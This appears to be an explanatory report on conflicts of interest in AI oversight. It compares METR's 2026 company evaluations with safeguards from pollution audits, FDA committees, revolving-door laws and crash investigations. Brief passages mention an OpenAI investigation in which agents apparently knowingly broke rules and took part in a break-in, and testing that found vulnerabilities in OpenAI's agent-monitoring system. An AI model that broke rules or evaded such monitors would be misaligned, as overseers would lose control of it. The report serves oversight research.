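Companies' power to alter METR's text varied a good deal during 2026, even for a single company. According to METR posts collected in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the four companies in that report could approve which of their non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control. METR (2026) gave Anthropic more say over a short evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe the strongest such power, which Anthropic did not use.

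| METR's work in 2026 | What the company could do to the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Withhold its non-public evidence | METR kept control of the conclusions |
| Investigation at OpenAI, August | Redact non-public information | OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning |
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Review and edit | METR approved the final wording |
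| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment, October | Redact any part or veto publication | No redactions, but minor changes to wording and method |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

The number of redactions is a poor measure of how much influence a company had. Anthropic removed a great deal in November, but METR could tell readers so and say whether its findings depended on the missing parts. In October Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers wrote the review knowing that the company could block its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues say that none of their conclusions changed during Anthropic's review, which rules out pressure at that stage but not caution while they were writing.

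They had agreed to those terms before Anthropic changed its approach, and they expected different terms in future. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the new approach, including "employee-like access" for METR and a promise that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

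The OpenAI investigation shows that a developer can give outside researchers access to sensitive material while limiting what they publish. The researchers' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public report to 30, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. Marked paraphrases are much better than undisclosed omissions, though they lose some of the tone that a reader might use to judge whether an agent knew it was breaking a rule.

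Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter, as does access, according to EconoTimes. Her company may become one of Anthropic's evaluators, but the point about repeatable tests does not depend on that. Anyone with the right access can rerun an attack on a monitor, but an interview with an Anthropic researcher about what is slowing the company down is much harder to repeat. Most of the interview's value may also be in details the company will not let anyone publish.

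### What METR's rules cover

METR's rules deal well with the most obvious conflict, money from the companies it examines. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its assessments. It therefore doesn't have to worry about losing a fee, as an auditor hired under the White House accord would.

METR's funding comes mainly from donations by foundations and individuals, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. The UK's AI Security Institute has also funded it. METR refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. This excludes many of the people who care most about AI safety and have money to give, because they work for those companies.

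METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies. In the November assessment, METR disclosed that one member of the team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, received an offer and turned it down. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

Job talks like these are a serious conflict while they last, as the patent examiners' leniency towards their future employers suggests. Turning down the job removed the prospect of a salary, but not any goodwill the talks had created. A reviewer can catch a biased calculation fairly easily, but will find it much harder to notice a question the person never asked in an interview, because the reviewer would have to think of it themselves.

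Embedded assessments will probably produce more offers of this kind. An evaluator who spends eleven weeks in a company's offices gets to know the people there, and the company gets to see how good the evaluator is. A New York Fed employee thought he saw capture set in within three weeks. METR's staff were inside Anthropic for nearly four times as long and still published criticism of the company at the end, although they did not have the years of contact that bank examiners may have.

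METR's ban on donations does not cover everyone with a stake in the companies. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and it has received grants on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn. Both men were early investors in Anthropic. There is no evidence that either has tried to influence METR's findings, and Tallinn signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, so his views on safety might well outweigh his interest in the shares. But if METR bars a $1,000 gift from a junior engineer at Anthropic, readers may reasonably ask how it treats much larger sums from people who have invested in the company.

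The free computing credits are harder to classify. METR's staff cannot take them as personal income, and without them an evaluator would have to raise a great deal of money to run its tests. The credits for the OpenAI investigation alone were worth several times an ordinary research salary. However, METR also uses free credits for its research and engineering, so a company that withdrew them would disrupt work unrelated to that company.

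Anthropic's definition of an independent evaluator excludes anyone who holds equity in the company or depends on it financially or operationally. METR clearly meets the equity condition. Whether it meets the other condition depends on whether the credits, desks and laptops it received from Anthropic count as dependence. If these count as operational dependence, no embedded evaluator could qualify, so Anthropic presumably means something narrower.

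### The value of the next invitation

METR relies heavily on companies' cooperation to evaluate their models. Its website lists fifteen reports on particular models or groups of models since 2023, twelve of them produced in partnership with a developer. The other three covered only models that anyone can download and run, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR could also buy ordinary access to a released American model, but not to an unreleased one or to a company's internal data.

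If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped inviting METR, METR could still publish research, but it could not repeat the examinations that have made it influential. Bot Mutiny reports that METR noted in the November assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. The FTC's inquiry, which covers METR as well as the developers, adds a different pressure.

METR has so far kept its access to Anthropic despite criticizing the company's work. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other criticisms, METR thought the company's survey of how its staff used AI had too small a sample and badly framed questions. Three months later, METR's staff were working inside Anthropic with more access than before.

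Anthropic may have wanted both honest criticism and the credibility of inviting a known critic. By October it had also signed the White House accord, which included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. These reasons all favour continued access for now, but they might not be enough if a finding threatened Anthropic's share price or exposed its managers to a lawsuit. METR has not yet published such a finding.

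In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight or accountability. Its examinations have since become much deeper, and some people now treat its reports as audits, but it still has no power to demand documents or order a developer to fix problems.

### Does criticism show independence?

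A critical report is evidence that the evaluator is independent, and the evidence is stronger when the criticism does more damage to the company. Suppose a reader thinks an evaluator is equally likely to be independent or to be softening its reports. If an independent evaluator would publish a certain mild criticism 60% of the time and one that softens its reports would publish it 40% of the time, seeing that criticism should raise the reader's confidence in the evaluator's independence from 50% to only 60%. If the criticism is so damaging that the independent evaluator would publish it 40% of the time and the other only 5%, the reader's confidence should rise to about 89%.

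By this measure, the headline finding about Anthropic's speed is weak evidence of independence. News that the company was improving its models twice as fast as before might alarm regulators, but it might also delight investors who were about to buy its shares. METR's complaint about the redactions and its correction of the August risk report are better evidence, since neither obviously helped Anthropic.

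The report on OpenAI's agents is harder to judge. It described alarming behaviour that OpenAI surely wished had never happened, but the break-in was already public, and OpenAI gained some credit by opening its records. A finding that particular managers had ignored warnings would have been far more damaging. The agreed scope excluded that question, so its absence from the report is not evidence of leniency or independence.

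An evaluator can be honest about everything it sees and still produce a report acceptable to the company, because the company chose what it would see. METR's published criticisms are a reason to trust its account of the evidence it saw. They are much less informative about the compute figures Anthropic withdrew, the months OpenAI left out, or any company that might have left the Frontier Risk Report without notice.

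METR also cannot make a company act on its findings. In another exercise, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this.

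## Which safeguards reduce these conflicts?

The best-tested way to reduce an examiner's conflict of interest is to stop the company being examined from choosing and paying the examiner. Few governments or industries do this. More often, they ask examiners to disclose their interests, stay out of certain cases or wait before lobbying former colleagues. These measures are easier to adopt, but each leaves some ties in place, and the evidence for them is weaker.

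### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must send the state regulator a yearly report by an outside auditor, who visits three times to measure the factory's smoke and waste water. When the High Court set up this scheme in 1996, it let each factory choose and pay its auditor and relied on other rules to prevent abuse. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report.

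These rules did not make the reports reliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. Factories paid about 24,000 on average, so an auditor doing a proper audit at that price would have lost about 16,000. Auditors reportedly sold some reports for as little as 10,000. Many evidently skipped measurements and made up the results.

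The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories, mostly textile plants, in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They randomly assigned half to the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
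| Fee | Whatever the two agreed, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Repeat checks | None that auditors expected | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The colleges checked factories without warning, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. They never audited such factories themselves, so they had no customers to protect. If each factory had an independent 20% chance of a check, an auditor who invented reports for ten factories would escape every check only about 11% of the time.

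### Effects on false reports and pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. An invented figure just under the limit is unlikely to attract the regulator's attention.

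Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the reform did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and any change in air pollution was too small to detect. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

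The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because most of the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in under 10% of cases when the factory exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases when it exceeded a limit more than tenfold. Better audits would probably have changed much less if the regulator had ignored them.

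Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions and that they counted only part of what factories spent on cleaning up.

### Why the parts are hard to separate

The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and repeat checks together, and the sample was too small to test each part alone. The parts also depend on one another. Repeat checks would have less effect if factories still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would keep getting work. An auditor who was paid more but not checked could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the factory. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old fee, they would lose money on every honest report.

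There are some clues about the effects of individual parts of the new system. When the accuracy bonuses began in the second year, reported pollution at factories under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to factories under the old one, after falling through the first year. The timing suggests that the bonuses made auditors more truthful, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at factories under the old system soon after a surprise check, presumably because they realised that another could follow.

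Other evidence supports changing who pays the evaluator. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies appeared to have more business at stake.

Even so, in every audit market the researchers knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities, but Congress ordered a study instead, and the SEC never adopted the plan.

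Auditors who are assigned and paid centrally do not need to please clients to get paid or rehired. They may still like a factory's manager or hope for a job there, though the factory cannot pick a friend as its auditor. The experiment by Duflo and colleagues lasted only two years, and with more time auditors might have learned to collude with the colleges that checked them. For companies with complicated accounts, they suggest keeping each auditor for longer than a year, since learning the client's business is expensive.

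The result is hard to apply elsewhere mainly because the auditors in Gujarat were taking physical measurements. A college could check their numbers against a second water sample, but an investigator's interpretation of managers' messages can't be checked in the same way.

### Disclosure

An examiner can disclose any kind of tie, including a friendship or an old quarrel that rules about shareholdings would miss. Disclosure also takes little effort, and *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, reports that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes it. But disclosure leaves the tie in place and relies on the audience to allow for any bias.

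Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether people discount advice when they know the adviser has a conflict of interest. Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from someone who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and only some of the people they advised knew this.

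People who knew about an adviser's conflict of interest generally did not discount the advice enough. Advisers also exaggerated more when they had to disclose the conflict. According to Cain and colleagues, they did this to offset the discount they expected, and because they felt freer to mislead people once they had warned them.

A hypothetical example shows how disclosure can leave people worse off. Suppose the jar holds $20. An adviser who hides a conflict says $24, and the other person subtracts $1 and guesses $23. An adviser who discloses the conflict says $28, and the other person subtracts $3 and guesses $25. The second person discounts the advice by three times as much, but is off by $5 instead of $3.

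Other experiments have found more favorable results for disclosure. Some researchers also argue that feedback, penalties and professional norms restrain real advisers more than they restrain participants in a laboratory game. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but the objection is a good one, because a doctor with industry ties usually believes her own advice and her patients have no deliberate lie to detect.

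Reputation may help in some markets. Deck and Tracy also used coin jars in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, but their advisers had reputations to protect. They argue that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. That argument holds only if clients want the truth. Gujarat's auditors also competed hard for clients, but those clients were the factories they audited.

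*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it directly alongside unbiased advice. A second opinion from someone with no conflict of interest may therefore be more useful to readers than a longer disclosure statement.

These experiments test disclosure to people who must decide how much to trust the advice, not to someone who can reassign the work. If the engineer tells her agency about her friend on Lab B's monitoring team, the agency can send someone else to interview him. A member of the public who reads about the friendship in a footnote can only guess how it affected the report.

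### Recusal, sale of shares and waivers

Recusal keeps a person with a conflict out of the decision. The main US criminal law on conflicts of interest, 18 U.S.C. 208, forbids executive branch officials from working personally and substantially on a particular matter that would affect their own financial interests. Investigating and giving advice both count, so an official cannot avoid the law by leaving the final decision to someone else. A deliberate violation is punishable by up to five years in prison.

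The ban also applies when the matter would affect the finances of the official's spouse, minor child or business partner, or of an organisation where the official works or is negotiating for a job. The engineer would therefore have to leave the Lab B case as soon as she began discussing a job there. But hoping for an offer does not trigger the ban, and the patent examiners who favoured future employers may have done so long before any negotiations began.

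An official who wants to keep working on the case can sell the shares. If the government requires the sale, the official can usually apply before selling to postpone the tax on any profit by reinvesting the money in government bonds or broad investment funds. A sale ends the financial interest, but it can be costly for someone who expects the shares to rise.

The third option is a waiver, which the official must get before starting the work. The official describes the interest in full, and the person responsible for the appointment decides in writing that it is too small to be likely to affect the official's work. For members of federal advisory committees, the test is whether the need for their services outweighs the possible conflict. The public can usually request a copy of the waiver.

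Regulations also exempt many small holdings automatically. The long-standing limits on listed shares have been $15,000 for companies that are parties to a case and $25,000 for companies that the case affects only indirectly. Like Project Zero's 90-day deadline, a fixed limit leaves little room for favouritism.

The regulations include an example similar to the engineer's situation. A member of a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committee is reviewing a new lung cancer drug and owns $20,000 of shares in the company that makes the only competing drug. Approval would hurt that company's sales, but the member may take part because the holding is under $25,000. The engineer could also take part if Lab A's shares were publicly traded and her holding were as small. With shares worth several years' salary, she would have to sell them, obtain a waiver or leave the case.

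The FDA's committees also provide some evidence about what happens when people with conflicts stay. Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 meetings of its drug committees and found that 28% of members and consultants disclosed a conflict, but only 1% stepped aside. Excluding people with conflicts would have made the votes less favourable to the drugs under review in most cases, but would not have reversed any outcome.

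Pham-Kanter (2014), who studied a longer series of FDA votes, found that members tended to favour a drug if their only financial ties were to its maker. Members with ties to several companies showed no such tendency. Neither study can show how the same people would have voted without their ties. Still, the results suggest that officials should grant waivers more readily to an expert with small ties to many companies than to one who depends on a single company.

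The criminal conflict-of-interest law mostly covers money and does not mention friends or old enemies. Under a separate ethics rule, officials should consider stepping aside when a reasonable person would question their impartiality, including in cases involving an employer they left within the past year. That rule would do little about the engineer's years at Lab A, because Lab A is not a party to the case and she left a year ago.

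Waivers are also weak because the official who grants one often wants the expert's help and so has a reason to judge the conflict minor. A written explanation makes that judgment easier to challenge, but it does not remove the expert's conflict of interest.

### Cooling-off periods

US laws have restricted moves between government and private employers since at least the late 1800s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments*. The current law, 18 U.S.C. 207, mainly limits former officials' contact with the government. It generally does not stop them from taking a job. *Post-Employment*, from the US Office of Government Ethics, explains the first two of its main restrictions:

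| Former official | What they may not do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Worked personally and substantially on a case with specific parties | Represent anyone before the government on that case | Permanently |
| Was responsible for such a case in their last year | Represent anyone before the government on that case | Two years |
| Held a senior post | Contact their former agency to influence it on any matter | One year |
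| Held a senior post | Represent or advise a foreign government or political party | One year |

A senior SEC lawyer can join a firm that defends companies against the SEC as soon as she leaves. For a year she may not write to the SEC for a client or attend a meeting with its staff, but she can advise colleagues who do, and she can discuss SEC business with members of Congress. Covington's *Don't Get Stuck in the Revolving Door* (2025) warns companies that they may hire an official and then discover that such restrictions keep her from doing much of the job.

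For most officials, the one-year ban depends on salary. In 2021 it applied to those with basic pay of at least $172,400. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) used this threshold to find out how much officials value private jobs. They examined pay records for 22 million federal employees from 2004 to 2021 and looked for unusual numbers of people earning just below the threshold.

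They found such clusters at 33 agencies, including the SEC and several bank regulators. They estimate that, on average, 49% of employees there give up about $6,400 in pay to stay below the threshold. Earlier in their careers, these employees had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues, but they advanced more slowly as they approached the threshold. They were also more likely to leave government and become lobbyists. In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching (2025) found that congressional staff also adjusted their pay to stay under a similar limit.

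The SEC provides the best test of whether a ban changes how officials do their work. The agency was exempt from 2003 until 2014, and salaries there clustered below the threshold only after the exemption ended. Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared 609 enforcement lawyers who earned within $5,000 of the threshold. After the exemption ended, those just above the threshold, who now faced the ban, brought more cases than those just below it, including more fraud cases and more cases that the accused companies contested. The study concludes that the prospect of private jobs had been making the lawyers more lenient.

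This seems to contradict deHaan and colleagues' finding that SEC lawyers who left for specialist defence firms had been tougher. But their study covered only cases the SEC had filed. This one also counted how many cases each lawyer brought, so a lawyer who quietly dropped cases would appear more lenient.

Self-selection could explain part of the SEC result. Lawyers could influence which side of the threshold they were on, and the share just below it rose from 64% to 94% after the change. The few who stayed above it may have cared more about enforcement and less about private jobs.

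### What cooling-off periods cost

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also used a mathematical model to estimate what other policies would do. Its predictions for the standard bans are small:

| Change in policy | Leniency | People willing to work for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the one-year ban | Up 1.7% | Up 0.2% |
| Extend it to two years | Down 0.5% | Down 0.13% |
| Double the chance of catching and reprimanding lenient officials | Down 50% | Down 4.1% |

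The last row comes from the same researchers' *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023). On these figures, for each percentage point of recruits lost, extending the ban reduces leniency by about four percentage points and better detection reduces it by about twelve. The longer ban does so little partly because more people would keep their pay below the threshold to avoid it. The estimates depend on the model's assumptions, and better detection would be hard to achieve in practice. But the estimates suggest that reviewing officials' work while they are in the job may achieve more than restricting where they go next.

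*Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) used recruitment data from US state legislatures to compare states that adopted cooling-off laws at different times between 1968 and 2022. The laws reduced the share of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year of leaving by 3.9 percentage points, from a base of 6.1%.

The average number of new candidates per race also fell by 0.14, from a base of 0.92. Moderates and independents were especially likely to stay away, perhaps because people with strong political views want the job regardless of the career prospects it offers afterward. Sitting legislators became more likely to run again, and more candidates faced no opponent.

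Elected politicians differ from inspectors, so these effects may not be the same size for inspectors. The study found mixed evidence on whether the laws put off better-educated candidates, and research on local politicians in Italy found that similar rules raised their education levels. An AI agency might still lose the recruits it most needs, since people with good outside offers give up more by accepting a ban. It might also be left with people who accept the restrictions because they have strong views about AI, and those views could bias their work too.

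Agencies can also exaggerate how much these safeguards hurt recruitment. According to POGO's *SEC Finally Finalizes Revolving Door Rule*, the SEC justified its exemption from a revolving-door ban by arguing that the ban made it hard to recruit talented people from industry. Its inspector general warned in 2011 that the exemption invited abuse. Two and a half years later, the SEC said it was "no longer experiencing undue hardship" in finding qualified staff. The hardship may have been real at first, but an expiry date on the exemption would have made the SEC prove that hardship again much sooner.

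Other studies suggest that restricting officials' later jobs helps in some settings and has little effect in others. Fisman and colleagues describe research by Brancaccio and Kang, who found that cities issued simpler bonds after states restricted the later jobs of officials who negotiated them, which suggests that the banks selling the bonds had less influence. An earlier study of electricity regulators found only limited effects on prices. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article recommends tailoring restrictions to the agency and the official's new job.

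### Manufacturers at the crash site

Some investigations need help from the company that may be at fault. After an air crash, the manufacturer usually knows the aircraft best and may have the most to lose. When the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates a crash, it lets the manufacturer help establish the facts but not write the conclusions.

The NTSB may invite any organisation to become a "party" if its staff, products or activities were involved in an accident and it can provide useful technical experts. The parties usually include the airline, the makers of the aircraft and engines, and the pilots' union. They may not send lawyers or anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages. Their experts join groups that examine the engines, the flight recorders and other evidence. An NTSB investigator leads each group, and the members check its factual notes for errors.

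The parties can then submit their own proposed conclusions, which the NTSB makes public, but NTSB staff write the analysis and its board decides the probable cause. The parties also have reason to check one another, since a manufacturer may prefer to blame the pilots, while the pilots' union may prefer to blame the aircraft.

The investigation of USAir Flight 427, a Boeing 737 that crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, shows why this separation matters. Boeing's engineers studied test data on a valve in the rudder system and found that a jam could make the rudder move the wrong way. Boeing still argued that the evidence did not prove this had happened on Flight 427, and suggested that the pilots might have caused the crash. The NTSB used Boeing's knowledge but did not accept its explanation, concluding in 1999 that a jammed valve had most likely moved the rudder.

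The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand records and punish parties to an investigation that break its rules. In 2024 Boeing gave reporters unpublished details from the investigation of a door panel that had blown out of a 737 in flight, so the NTSB cut off the company's access to information from that investigation. Boeing remained a party, so investigators could still use its expertise.

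RAND, a research organisation, criticised the system in *Safety in the Skies* (1999), a study the NTSB commissioned. The companies that help with an investigation often face lawsuits over the same crash, so they have a reason to steer investigators away from their own mistakes. They can also learn things that help them prepare for court, while passengers' families, who may be suing them, do not get the same access.

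RAND was also concerned that the NTSB's staff were overworked and, in complicated accidents, could lack the expertise or equipment to check what a manufacturer told them. The investigators would then write the analysis themselves but have to base it on facts they could not verify. RAND recommended keeping the party system and making more use of independent experts from universities and government laboratories.

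No one has compared similar crashes investigated with and without parties, so the evidence for the party system consists mainly of individual cases and expert reviews. Crash investigators can also check a company's account against wreckage and flight recorders, an advantage that many other investigations lack. The PCAOB's limit on accountants among its board members serves a similar purpose.

### How the safeguards compare

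Of these safeguards, only bringing in experts from outside a profession or cause does much about loyalty to it. The others address different ties, so an agency can combine them.

| Safeguard | Tie it addresses | Strength of evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside body assigns and pays examiners, and others repeat some of their checks | Fees and the hope of being rehired | Strong for measurements, from one randomised experiment; untested for judgments about managers | Central funding, extra checks and companies' resistance |
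| Disclosure to the audience | Any tie the examiner reveals | Mixed; it made advice worse in some experiments | Little money, but examiners may feel free to exaggerate |
| Recusal | Financial interests and current job negotiations | Indirect, mainly from FDA committee votes | Loss of expertise |
| Sale of shares | Financial interest in a company | Little direct evidence, but the interest clearly ends | Lost profits and fewer willing experts |
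| Waivers | None; the expert works despite the tie | Weak | The risk of bias remains |
| Cooling-off periods | Future jobs that depend on contact with former colleagues | Moderate that they change behaviour; weak that longer bans help much | Fewer recruits, and officials who adjust their pay to avoid the ban |
| Interested companies supply facts but not conclusions | Companies' influence over the verdict | Limited to individual cases and expert reviews | Independent staff who can check what the companies say |

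## How could these safeguards work in AI oversight?

People with ties to AI companies could still help an agency investigate one, as long as someone without ties leads the work and the company under investigation doesn't choose or pay the team. Researchers, evaluators and members of Congress have proposed parts of such a system. Their proposals have fairly detailed rules on shares and disclosure, but most are vaguer about who would choose and pay the examiners, even though changing that is the reform with the best evidence behind it.

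### Deeper audits, stricter rules

A clean audit means little unless readers know how thorough it was. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four "AI Assurance Levels", with stricter conflict-of-interest rules for deeper audits. They present the costs only as rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | Cost | Rules on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; one AI system and a little private information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Standard disclosure of conflicts |
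| 2 | Months; internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Cooling-off periods, more than one source of revenue, disclosed contract terms |
| 3 | Several years; any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Payment from someone other than the company; an oversight body reads the unredacted reports |
| 4 | Continuous; surprise inspections and checks on hardware | Several million dollars a year | Several independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement |

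Auditors at level 1 take most of the company's statements on trust, and even at level 2 they assume the company is not actively deceiving them. The agency would need something like level 3, where auditors can read internal messages about safety and interview everyone relevant, to find out whether Lab B's managers knew the monitoring was weak. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 if large investments began soon. In the meantime, they recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

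The weakness of this scheme is that the company can keep paying its auditors until level 3. Gujarat's auditors made up results in routine yearly checks of smoke and waste water, so there is little reason to trust even simple audits without independent payment.

### The lead auditor and the rest of the team

Under the same proposal, the lead auditor could not directly own shares in the audited company and would have to disclose indirect interests, such as a stake in a fund that holds its shares. Other team members could own shares if they disclosed them. A public register would list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes.

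Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, in either direction. If a long period would exclude too many experts, recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. The auditor would have to justify any exception and disclose it prominently.

A subcontractor might then do all the important work while the lead auditor only signed the report. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk but point out that it exists under any conflict rule. They suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved financial audits. Having to sign gives lead auditors a reason to check the work, but they may still lack the knowledge to do so.

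The rule on shares also has a gap. It would not stop the hypothetical engineer from leading an audit of Lab B, because she owns shares in Lab A but none in Lab B. She might have to disclose the shares, but she would still decide what the report said about her old company's closest competitor. A better rule would bar the lead from owning shares in any frontier developer.

Audit firms would also have to keep audits separate from consulting and avoid earning so much of their revenue from one client that it threatened their independence. In other fields, the limit for one client is typically 10% or 15% of revenue, which would be hard to meet in AI. A firm that earned equal fees from five frontier developers would need at least a quarter of its revenue to come from other clients to meet the 15% limit, and at least half to meet the 10% limit. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit.

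An auditor's pay also must not depend on its findings. This rule is necessary but weak, because an auditor with a fixed fee can still hope for next year's contract. The paper calls for progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors, but doesn't choose one. It lists payment by insurers, business customers or a fund run by a regulator, and levies on the whole industry.

Insurers do have a reason to want accurate audits, since they pay for accidents. But an insurer that has capped its cover at $500 million loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one, so it may care too little about the worst risks. (Two of the paper's many authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, and several others work for evaluators that might carry out such audits.)

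A compulsory levy looks more promising, and it would not need to be large. If level 3 audits cost $5 million a year at each of five developers, the total would be $25 million, less than a tenth of the PCAOB's planned budget for 2027.

### Who would audit the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB to inspect AI auditors. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. It could test an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and checking whether both auditors reached the same conclusions.

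Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body whose board would have significant representation from outside the AI and auditing industries. The PCAOB similarly limits the number of accountants on its board to two, but that did not prevent the SEC from replacing all but one of the board's members. To make such replacements harder, Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove members, and would draw funding from several sources. However, governments that disagree could leave seats empty, and the United States might not accept foreign appointees with power over its leading companies.

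### What the evaluators have agreed among themselves

Eight research and evaluation groups, including METR and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, covers access, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, publication of methods and protection of sensitive information. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether AI models could help people make biological weapons, helped write the standard and describes how it applies it.

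SecureBio accepts no funding that depends on its results and discloses any funding and other relevant conflicts. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential information, but they cannot remove a result because it makes them look bad. If SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

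AEF-1 does not stop a developer from paying its evaluator. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment and takes nothing from others. Reimbursement tempts an evaluator less than a profitable contract would, but it still pays the salaries of staff who may want the work to continue. METR is stricter and accepts no payment for its assessments.

Evaluators wrote the AEF-1 standard for themselves, as chemical companies did with Responsible Care. They have more reason to follow it than the chemical companies had to follow theirs, because an evaluator known for leniency is of little use to anyone who wants the truth. But a company that wants a favourable report may prefer a lenient evaluator. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, insurers and charitable donors pay for independent checks on whether published assessments meet AEF-1. These checks would at least let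 readers see who broke the rules.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also advises evaluators to disclose any potential conflicts of interest in how they produce and report results. This advice is useful, but the coin-jar experiments suggest that readers who learn of an author's conflict may not know how far to discount the report.

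### Working inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a developer see more but also form closer ties there. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence because AI companies change their models and safeguards so often that reviews can quickly become outdated. The US nuclear regulator likewise stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant.

Charnock and colleagues oppose excluding everyone with a past connection to a developer. A blanket ban would treat someone who left years ago like someone who left last month. They want evaluators to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, with a response proportionate to each conflict. Whoever decides which conflicts matter would have considerable discretion, and an understaffed evaluator has a reason to dismiss them all.

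They also suggest moving evaluators to other work between reviews to keep them from growing too close to one company's staff. However, each new team has to learn the company's systems from the beginning, and there may not be enough people to replace the previous team. METR sent six people to Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Teams of that size at five developers would require 30 people at once. Brundage and colleagues estimated METR's entire staff at between about 21 and 50 in January. Where rotation is impossible, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' coworkers outside the company review the findings from time to time.

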